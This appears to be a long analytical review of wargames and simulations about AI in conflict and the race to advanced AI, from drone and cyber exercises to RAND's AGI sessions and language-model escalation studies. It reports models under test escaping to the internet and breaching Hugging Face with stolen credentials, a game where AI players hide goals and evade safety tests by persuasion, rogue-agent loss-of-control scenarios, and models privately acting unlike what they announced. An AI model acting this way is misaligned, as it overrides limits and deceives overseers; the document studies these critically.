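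In Aquatic Tiger, China began by imposing a quarantine on Taiwan that it called domestic law enforcement. The American team flooded the area with drones and other surveillance, and some of the drones operated under private or deniable cover. Because the drones were hard to detect, they were poor at signaling. Aircraft and satellites took better pictures for public release, and China did not change its plans. RAND's players had also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason, based on Aquatic Tiger, is that an adversary cannot be deterred by forces it does not see.

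In the second turn a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coastguard ship and then exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. Garlauskas does not say who was responsible. The Chinese team assumed that the Americans were involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. This is the game's most useful moment for studying escalation, because the Chinese players did not wait for proof, although the American players had valued the drones partly because nobody could prove whose they were. If the control team introduced the explosion, the game shows only how one team playing China reacted to such an incident, not that drones would cause one.

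The control team shaped the rest of the war by ruling that China would destroy drones in the shallow Taiwan Strait faster than new ones could get in, and that a single drone's small warhead would do little to a large ship. Swarms of drones did sink Chinese ships farther south, in the Luzon Strait. The Blue team's leader later disputed the warhead ruling, arguing that large numbers of drones could act as a movable minefield in waters that no other American weapon could reach. Neither side had test results to settle the dispute, so a second game could try both assumptions.

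Albacore, which makes underwater drones, paid for the game and gave technical advice. The Atlantic Council says it kept control of the conclusions, and the main one is that the drones are useful but not decisive. The recommendations are more favorable to the company. They include having Congress follow up on buying the drones and consider making exports easier.

The players also did not work out how anyone would authorise a drone to kill, which is the decision that makes such a weapon autonomous. Garlauskas writes in the brief that current American restrictions might be hard to satisfy without a link between the drone and a person with authority to fire, and a submerged drone has to avoid using such a link.

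### Congress against a simulated Beijing

On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. The organisers' account, CSIS's *Red Kraken*, is named after the AI agent that played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The organisers call the event a tabletop exercise, although it had an opponent and scoring rules.

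Each side spread tokens over ten targets. Five were physical transport systems, such as ports and railways, and five concerned AI, including logistics software and sensor data. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers defended broadly, and the agent attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the next move it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software that shippers depend on. In the last move it attacked the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo.

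CSIS concludes that each defensive choice revealed the defender's priorities and let the attacker move to weaker targets. The scoring rule makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an illustrative figure) and the attacker sees the defence before it moves. Winning all ten targets would take the attacker 60 tokens, the defender's 30 plus three more for each target. The five targets that need the fewest tokens would take at most half of that, so the attacker can win at least five however the defender places its tokens. Real defenders may well face the same disadvantage, but in the exercise it was an assumption.

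The exercise also assumed a threat from China. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the notice for the event, says the exercise would examine what follows if China obtains AI at the level of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* quotes Representative Michael McCaul's estimate that China is three to five months behind. The same article reports that American intelligence agencies do not think China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027. Players also had to consider whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse, but the tokens measured only attack and defence.

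The exercise probably worked as a teaching tool because it made lawmakers choose which systems to leave exposed. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), McCaul called it important for treating cyber as a front line of war and added that it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The exercise could not support the call for a decisive lead, because nobody played a version in which America's lead was larger or smaller.

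### Escalation, assumed and discovered

| Game | What the designers or control group supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Army Futures Command, 2019 | Technologies, budgets and the 10 per cent limit | Proxies and propaganda as the answer to American technology |
| RAND, 2020 | How the machines react, and how fast | Autonomy settings as a show of resolve; a sharper conflict after the first deaths |
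| Lin-Greenberg, 2022 | A downed aircraft, with or without a crew | Milder responses when nobody was on board |
| CSIS, 2023 | Every move by the rival | Stronger conventional attacks when the rival's AI was unknown |
| Aquatic Tiger, 2025 | The drones' abilities and the effect of their warheads | Blaming the United States for the frigate without proof |
| CSIS, 2026 | China's AI, the targets and the token rule | Which American systems to leave exposed |

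The entries in the right-hand column show people being lenient about lost machines, less so about lost lives, and quick to act on a guess about what the other side's machines are or who sent them. No entry shows a machine starting a war. The most important missing number is therefore the rate of deadly accidents. The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games may outweigh the escalation from machine speed in RAND's if autonomous weapons rarely kill anyone by mistake, but not if they often do. A game designer can produce either result by setting the chance of a deadly accident at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

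The games played before 2025 also show what specialists believed about AI at the time. In 2019 the Army's teams bought image recognition and faster networks, and in 2023 players discussed algorithms that analyse intelligence for human leaders. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a mass scale, and some of the most worrying systems have come from commercial laboratories, as Jensen and colleagues expected in 2020. One of the ten targets in the 2026 exercise was prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. This attack applies only to systems that take instructions in ordinary language, which the 2019 game did not include.

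A real incident partly resembles the unexpected escalation by machines in RAND's wargaming. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models being tested on their hacking skills had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, to complete the test. No army was involved and nobody died, but game designers can cite the incident when deciding whether a machine might attack a bystander in pursuit of its assigned goal.

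## Games about a race to advanced AI

In a game RAND ran in spring 2025, four groups of officials and analysts were asked what an American president should do after AI agents that nobody controlled had attacked the country. The game was part of a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and others as a system that quickly goes on to exceed human ability. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that they doubt the American government will settle its policy in advance. They expect policy to grow out of crises, so they use games to rehearse the crises and find out what the government would lack.

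### Two hours with the Principals Committee

The format adapts an older RAND method called "The Day After" and needs no preparation from the players. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee. Each represents a department but does not have to imitate its actual head. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology otherwise stay as they are. In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on fictional intelligence reports and news, and the facilitator then leads a discussion of aims, options and consequences. RAND writes the options in advance and presents them as the work of the committee's staffs. The committee then recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the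 committee repeats the same steps. At the end the players review their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis.

This tabletop exercise has no opponent. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the news in the second turn is the same whether the committee advised restraint or retaliation. The sessions can therefore show what advisers want and where they disagree, but not whether their advice would have worked. They also leave little time for argument. With fourteen players, each would have less than nine minutes to speak even if the briefings took no time.

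A notetaker records the issues that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities that players wished for and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, that they thought the government should have. The notes include needs that the discussion only implied, so each list is partly the analysts' inference. These headings also shape the findings, because researchers who look for missing plans in every session will find some. RAND's reports regularly recommend writing such plans, but the specific plans that players asked for are more informative than the general finding that plans are missing.

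By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, one of the organisers. RAND's later summary, *"Day After" AGI Games*, gives the total as "hundreds" of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, both from RAND, each draw on 26 games. Both include games of a scenario called Business and Civil Society, played over overlapping periods, so some sessions may appear in both. A reader who trusts a recommendation more because it occurs in both reports could make the double-counting mistake that Rubel described.

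### Four crises and the advice they produced

| Scenario | Sessions | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year; an American company then claims to have got there and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the culprits prove to be AI agents that are spreading worldwide |
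| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system shuts American spies out of Chinese networks; cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race for similar weapons |

Robot Insurgency opens with an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and the committee does not know who launched it. All four groups argued about who was responsible. If it was China, players called the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If nobody controlled the attacking AI, they wanted Beijing's immediate help to lock down networks and stop it spreading. Mobilising against China would be hard to combine with the other two responses, which depend on its cooperation.

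Smith and colleagues therefore put rapid attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, first among their findings. The scenario strongly influenced this result, because the designers withheld the culprit's identity and made the committee address that uncertainty first. The conflict between the possible responses came from the players. They also listed measures that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

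In every session, players doubted that the United States could shut down its connected machines on a large scale, and asked whether it could switch off only the riskiest. They gave more aggressive advice because they were unsure whether further attacks would come. Many thought that a response to a rogue AI might come too late to work. The scenario encouraged this view, because by the second turn the agents were already taking over factories around the world.

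The players in Two Moonshots heard the same briefing but disagreed about what to do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that some thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. These players favoured aggressive action, even if it made relations with China less stable, and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI to humanity would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many players also wanted public investment and looser energy rules for American companies, and some discussed giving the companies access to classified data.

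Because the players all received the same briefing, their split came largely from beliefs they already held. The split is therefore good evidence of which belief a real committee's advice might depend on. But the size of each camp is weak evidence of opinion in Washington, because it depended on whom RAND invited. The players also had to judge claims they could not check, including whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company's test results amounted to AGI.

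In Cyber Surprise, a fictional Chinese system called LING MAO finds and repairs faults in software. As it works, American intelligence loses access to Chinese networks it had exploited for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker might instead be an AI that has escaped its operators or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

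According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's findings, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". The designers had created this urgency by writing the loss of access into the opening briefing. RAND could test the effect of the deadline by running a version of the game in which LING MAO exists but American access stays the same. If players still chose sabotage, fear of a lasting Chinese advantage would explain the choice better than the deadline.

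*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, whose advice was also influenced by the scenario. Players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes their nature, and whether governments should restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. The virus has already escaped in this scenario, so early detection can still save lives, but restricting the model that designed the virus can't. Players in a session set six months earlier might have ranked restrictions above surveillance. The "day after" setting tends to lead players to favour response over prevention unless the facilitator asks them to work backwards.

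In seven RAND games held between June 2025 and April 2026, China used online propaganda to exploit American anger about AI and jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* concludes that such propaganda succeeds because its audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. This may be right, but no one in the games played those audiences, so the conclusion is the opinion of former officials and other experts about the public.

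### Games with a rival who can answer

China appears in these sessions only in the text of a briefing. RAND has also designed games about how states deal with one another as AGI arrives. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one of them, Tsunami, in which national leaders have to absorb the technology into their economies, armies and societies. Another, Breakwater, focuses on an attack to slow the other side down, the most dangerous move in the race.

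RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force against its rival's AI industry, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more stable. It presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses, which is as much as a few early plays of the game can support.

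An example with invented numbers, not RAND's, shows why beliefs about the winner's lead could matter so much. Suppose a government expects to lose the race with a probability of 70 per cent. Losing does it 100 units of harm if the winner's lead proves decisive and 10 if it doesn't. Attacking the rival's data centres does it 30 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, but reduces the chance of losing to 20 per cent. Attacking therefore lowers the expected harm from 70 to 50 if the lead would be decisive, but raises it from 7 to 32 if it wouldn't.

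If the leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that the lead would be decisive, the expected harm from losing the race is 55. The total expected harm is then 38.5 (0.7 × 55) if they wait and 41 (30 + 0.2 × 55) if they attack, so they wait. If their estimate, which nobody can test, is instead 60 per cent, the expected harm from losing is 64. The total is then 44.8 if they wait and 42.8 if they attack, so they attack.

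Now suppose the rival has spread out its data centres and kept spare equipment, so that an attack still leaves a 40 per cent chance of losing. Attacking then never has the lower cost. Even leaders who are certain that the lead would be decisive face a cost of 70 whether they attack or not.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare in roughly this way. Mueller had earlier defended RAND's Baltic games against their critics. The two argue that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than an attempt to win the race or slow it.

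RAND has also studied the race mathematically. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out which strategies the rivals would choose. When the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, the rivals may, under some conditions, cooperate to limit the technology's spread. As in McHugh's small table of strategies, the answer depends on the payoffs that the analyst enters. A played game can help check one of these payoffs by showing whether players take a shared danger as seriously as the model assumes.

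### Forty-three plays of Intelligence Rising

The longest record of play comes from Intelligence Rising, which several researchers, some of them at Cambridge, have run since 2018. It began as a free-form role-play, but the designers gave it a full set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in the summer of 2019 and moved it online in 2020. Four or more teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete for researchers, computing power and data. Each team tries to advance along a technology tree, a chart on which one capability unlocks the next, to reach "radically transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

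*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. A race usually developed. Companies sided with their home governments and promised them that they would put safety first, but often neglected it internally. Theft of algorithms, or of the numerical weights that make up a trained model, was one of the most common events. Teams often reached the final technology at about the same time. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

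Cooperation was difficult and usually came only when governments stepped in, by nationalising companies in China or forming partnerships with them in the United States. Teams often deceived each other even after they had agreed to slow down. Good endings almost always depended on cooperation between rivals. Taiwan came up often but did not decide the outcome, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

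These findings come from the memories of three senior facilitators, collected by an expert in eliciting such judgements through structured questioning. When the facilitators say "often" or "usually", they are giving impressions of games up to four years old, and dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones. By Downes-Martin's reasoning, the facilitators were also among the most influential players in the games they describe. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a session that ended in disaster served that purpose especially well. Records of every team's orders would let an analyst count how many losing blocs used force.

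The facilitators acknowledge that people who know only what is public probably have a limited or flawed picture of AI development, and that their own views swing between optimism and pessimism. They also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Playing China's leaders is surely harder for an outsider.

In the game, American elections can bring in a president who reverses AI policy, while the Chinese team has no such interruption. This affects the statement that China is "generally more consistent and rational" about reducing risk. The difference may reflect real institutions, or it may come from the game's rules and players' ideas about Beijing.

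Turns can hide a lead, so the simultaneous finishes don't necessarily contradict the Two Moonshots players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage. If a turn represents a year, one team could finish eleven months before another and the game would still record a tie.

### When somebody plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, has a game in which one player represents the AI systems. Others represent the American government, China, AI companies, Europe and people who work on AI safety. The AI player draws the systems' goals at random. The AIs may share human aims, secretly pursue different ones or have some mixture of the two, and the other players don't know which.

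One participant has described two sessions of this exercise. In the first, the American government was more alarmed about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one. It would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI, and the AIs won easily.

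The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. In the first session, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China already lagged in computing power and had little to offer an American government and a leading company that did not fear losing control. But that session started only about nine months before AI far exceeded human abilities, which left little time for diplomacy. One of the organisers also thought China could have pressed harder for an early deal. Comparing only two sessions, with different players, can't separate the effects of China's weakness from those of its choices.

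The AI player relied on persuasion. Every important human had AI advisers, and the AIs used disputes between people to advance their own goals. The companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for outrageous behaviour, which the AIs avoided. During a power struggle inside one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's standing instructions. The participant doubted that real AI would be as persuasive as it was in the game, where someone had to judge whether each attempt at persuasion worked without a table of results to consult.

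Another surprise, which did not depend on the AI's abilities, was that Taiwan became more valuable after conventional missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add three a month, destroying 70 units raises a month of Taiwan's production from 3 per cent of the world's stock to 10 per cent. A side that attacks data centres to slow the race may therefore give everyone a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

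### Where the formats agree and differ

| | RAND's committee sessions | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise, two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides for China | The author of the scenario | A team | A player |
| Who decides for the AI | The author of the scenario | No separate player | A player with randomly drawn goals |
| Racing | Players divide over whether the first to AGI gains a lasting advantage | The usual course of play | Stopped when Washington wanted a pause |
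| Cooperation | Some recommend it, but nobody can accept or refuse | Agreements occur, and teams often cheat | Succeeded when Washington led, failed when Beijing did |
| Loss of control | Part of some scenarios | Companies promise safety and often neglect it | Happened in one session |

In both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, good endings usually came from cooperation between rivals, but the games differed in how hard cooperation was to achieve. Teams in Intelligence Rising often cheated on their agreements, while in the AI Futures session that Washington led, China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. The shared result is some evidence for the value of cooperation because the two games have different rules. It is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both groups of designers started from the belief that AI could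 soon change the balance of power between states. Since the games assume this belief, they can explore its consequences but can't provide evidence for it.

The formats also treat loss of control differently. In Robot Insurgency, players receive news of it in the second turn, so they learn how to react to it but not how to avoid it. In the AI Futures exercise, it depends on the goals drawn and on what the humans do, so a failure can be traced to particular decisions, such as relying on tests that look only for outrageous behaviour.

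### Who sits at the table

About two-thirds of the fifty players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and the rest were current or former officials. In the third of the four sessions, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while all eleven players in the fourth had worked in government. The question of who was responsible dominated every discussion, so its prominence does not seem to depend on the players' rank. RAND made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so differences between the groups are harder to interpret.

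The organisers first sought officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other security agencies, people recommended by invitees or RAND's experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a distraction was therefore less likely to take part. A committee with more sceptics might have spent much of the second turn of Two Moonshots asking whether the American company was exaggerating to get public money. Several donors who helped pay for the research also fund work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

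Later, 26 economic games brought in a wider group, including business and civil-society leaders and researchers from Europe and Asia as well as Americans. The players feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They also struggled to choose between adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China and slowly enough to protect workers at home. These worries may reflect the games' economic focus as well as the wider mix of players.

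RAND has also used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in sessions that each had fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). RAND would have to give American and European officials the same scenario to learn how much having American players affects the results. A European cabinet given the Two Moonshots briefing, for example, would have to respond to two foreign programmes, neither of which it controls.

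Chinese officials would change the discussion more. The main argument of a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is that some of the worst risks of AI cross borders and that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level talks with Washington. According to the commentary, China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue. Some Two Moonshots players thought America would have to give up part of its lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. A Chinese player could have told them what Beijing would give in return, and the Americans could have asked how anyone would check that China was keeping its word.

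### The scenarios and the events of 2026

RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. No attack like it occurred, though the Hugging Face breach resembled it on a much smaller scale. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. The models were trying to finish a test, whereas the agents in RAND's scenario have no known motive. The public explanation came from OpenAI itself, which fits the players' warning that the government would depend on private companies for information about an AI's behaviour. A new version of the scenario could include a player for the company who decides how soon to tell the government.

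Cyber Surprise assumes that China is first to build an exceptional cyber AI. In July 2026, lawmakers at a CSIS exercise considered what would happen if China caught up with Mythos, an American model. This suggests that Beijing is closer than Washington to the position of RAND's committee, with a rival's AI threatening its networks and its access to foreign ones. The Cyber Surprise sessions show that some American advisers would consider sabotage in that position. Breakwater addresses questions such as whether Chinese advisers would do the same, although its value there depends on who plays China.

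Two Moonshots is based on intelligence reports that China has decided to reach AGI within a year. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Xi Jinping gave a public speech that presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS interpreted the speech as declaring that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. An adviser who gave more weight to the Tsinghua commentary might see an opening for talks, so advisers could have the same disagreement over the public evidence as over RAND's invented intelligence.

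The estimate Representative McCaul gave that month, that China is three to five months behind, matters more to the scenario's second turn. If he is right, a Chinese company would reach AGI by the season after an American company did. An advantage that short would last only if the American company or the government could use AGI in those months to do something China could not later undo. Technical researchers could probably tell a committee more about whether that is possible than the committee could work out in two hours.

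## Language models as players

In the AI Futures exercise, a person played the AI systems. Other researchers have done the reverse and had AI systems play presidents and premiers. In these games, a language model reads the state of the game as text and chooses or writes its side's moves. League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months for a few dozen. The small number of plays is one of the main weaknesses of wargames, and this speed would fix it if a model's moves were evidence of anything beyond the model itself.

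### What the player reads

A language model keeps no memory of a game between turns, so a program has to send it all the relevant information each time. For a model to play Red in the island crisis, the designer would write a role sheet for Red's leaders, a report on the current position, a record of earlier turns and a request for a move. The program would then take the move from the model's reply and either apply the rules to it or pass it to the referee.

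Each text given to a language model can change how it plays. If the record of the game covers only the previous turn, a model playing Red will have no information in the third turn about Blue's offer of talks in the first. Its assessment of Blue will instead rest on the destroyer waiting a day's sailing away. A human player might also forget the offer, but the model lacks it because a programmer shortened the record.

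Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has two models lead rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one of the fullest examples of such a design. The powers are loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The role text describes President Alpha as young, cautious and worried about his image, and Premier Beta as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Alpha has more warheads and Beta has the larger army.

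Every turn, each model receives figures for both sides' forces and a list of what its opponent announced and did in the last five turns. If the opponent made a nuclear move that went far beyond what it had announced, the program keeps that move on the list for longer and reduces its weight by about 15 per cent a turn, so after four turns it still has about half its original weight. Payne borrowed this feature from research on how people remember extreme moments.

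His players choose from a menu of 30 actions, which makes games easy to compare. League and Dawson let their players write their own moves. A model playing Red could then propose something not on a menu, such as a joint inspection of the freighters, but a person or another model would have to decide what the proposal achieved.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day every country picked actions from a list that ran from diplomatic messages to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers gave each type of action points that rose steeply with its violence, then added them up into an escalation score.

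The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama-2 Chat and three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most likely to choose extreme violence. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a reposted Politico article, likens the crises to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan. It describes the results more starkly than the researchers did, as a general preference for aggressive escalation.

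*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Rivera's team had not done. The researchers gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than two hundred national security experts, who played in teams, and to teams simulated by OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to allow for differences between opponents.

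Payne objects that earlier studies mostly used single decisions or simplified payoffs, so no player could build or lose a reputation. This is less true of Rivera's simulations, which lasted many turns. But the same model played every country in each simulation, so the results did not show how different models deal with each other.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a rising power challenging a declining one, a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew, and six of them ended in a win well before the deadline.

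Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, then publicly announces an intention and privately chooses an action. The action need not match the stated intention, and both sides act at the same time.

The actions form a ladder, an idea Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. The lowest eight rungs are concessions, with complete surrender at the bottom. The next rung is a return to the starting positions (worth 0), followed by eleven kinds of pressure and conventional war (3 to 100) and ten nuclear rungs. The nuclear rungs range from hints that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125), through a limited nuclear strike (450), to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1,000). The models received the descriptions but not the numbers.

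The side that chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear moves have a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raises the action by one to three rungs. The opponent does not learn that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
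| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached rung 450 or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Full nuclear war | Never | Twice, by accident | Once, by choice |

(The third row includes the games in which a model played itself, which count twice.)

Claude did what it announced while the stakes were low. Around the first nuclear strikes, in the middle of the escalation ladder, it went beyond its announcement 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini was erratic at every level and described this as a deliberate tactic. But its role text often described its leader as unpredictable, and Claude wrote much the same thing when it played Premier Beta. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role.

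GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it announced restraint, followed through and lost. In the scenario about the government's survival, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for not carrying out its threats. Gemini had just cited that reputation in predicting a conventional attack when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 19. GPT-5.2 described the strikes as limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into full nuclear war, a level of escalation that it never chose itself.

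Luck is an unlikely explanation for the model's losses in all four open-ended games. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four about three times in a hundred. But the deadline may not be the cause either, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming texts. One says that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation. Another says that all options must be considered when the alternative is national destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

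Nuclear threats rarely worked. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, 27 per cent led the opponent to step down in the next turn. After a move at rung 450 or higher, the opponent stepped down 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

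### Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games

The result that attracted most attention was tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Payne counts a game if either side reached rung 450 or higher at least once, but on two of those rungs, 850 and 950, a state only threatens or prepares a strategic strike. He mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a threat on rung 350 into a strike.

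Counting by game rather than by choice also raises the figure. Six of the 30 rungs are at 450 or higher, so two players choosing rungs at random would reach that range at least once in about 99 of every 100 ten-turn games (1 − 0.8^20). The models chose these rungs far less often than random players would. Payne's appendix lists 28 such choices made before a game's final turn. Even if both players had made another on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11 per cent of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament. Nearly every game went nuclear, although about nine in ten choices stayed below a nuclear strike.

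The scoring also favours escalation. A player who expects its opponent to choose a full conventional assault loses territory by doing less and gains territory by doing more. The first use of a tactical nuclear weapon makes later threats against cities count for much more territory. The program tracks territory and military forces but not civilian deaths, and no ending rewards both sides for a settlement. Under these rules a concession helps only the opponent, which may be why no player made one.

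Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a war, because two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 gave each other's statements just as much credence and went 40 turns without getting beyond nuclear hints. What the players said they would do seems to have mattered more than how credible they were.

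### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson expected to see the same behaviour. They placed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over an old border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

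They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition, but warn that three set-ups with a few runs each can't establish this. Their design differs from Payne's in at least the aims and the form of the moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. They don't name the models, so the models may differ too.

| | Players set their own aims | The game sets an aim |
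|---|---|---|
| Players write their moves | Ways out found (League and Dawson) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson) |
| Players choose from a menu | Neither study | Nuclear use in most games (Payne) |

The top row is the most informative because only the aim changed between League and Dawson's last two set-ups. If the result holds up, a menu isn't necessary for nuclear use. But these two studies don't show whether a menu would lead to nuclear use without a set aim.

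Designers of wargames for people already know part of this problem. When a Red cell is ordered to escalate, its escalation is not evidence of how the country it represents would behave. People probably respond to scoring too, since players used nuclear weapons far more often in the online game SIGNAL, where they earned points, than in the cabinet discussions that Schneider and colleagues ran.

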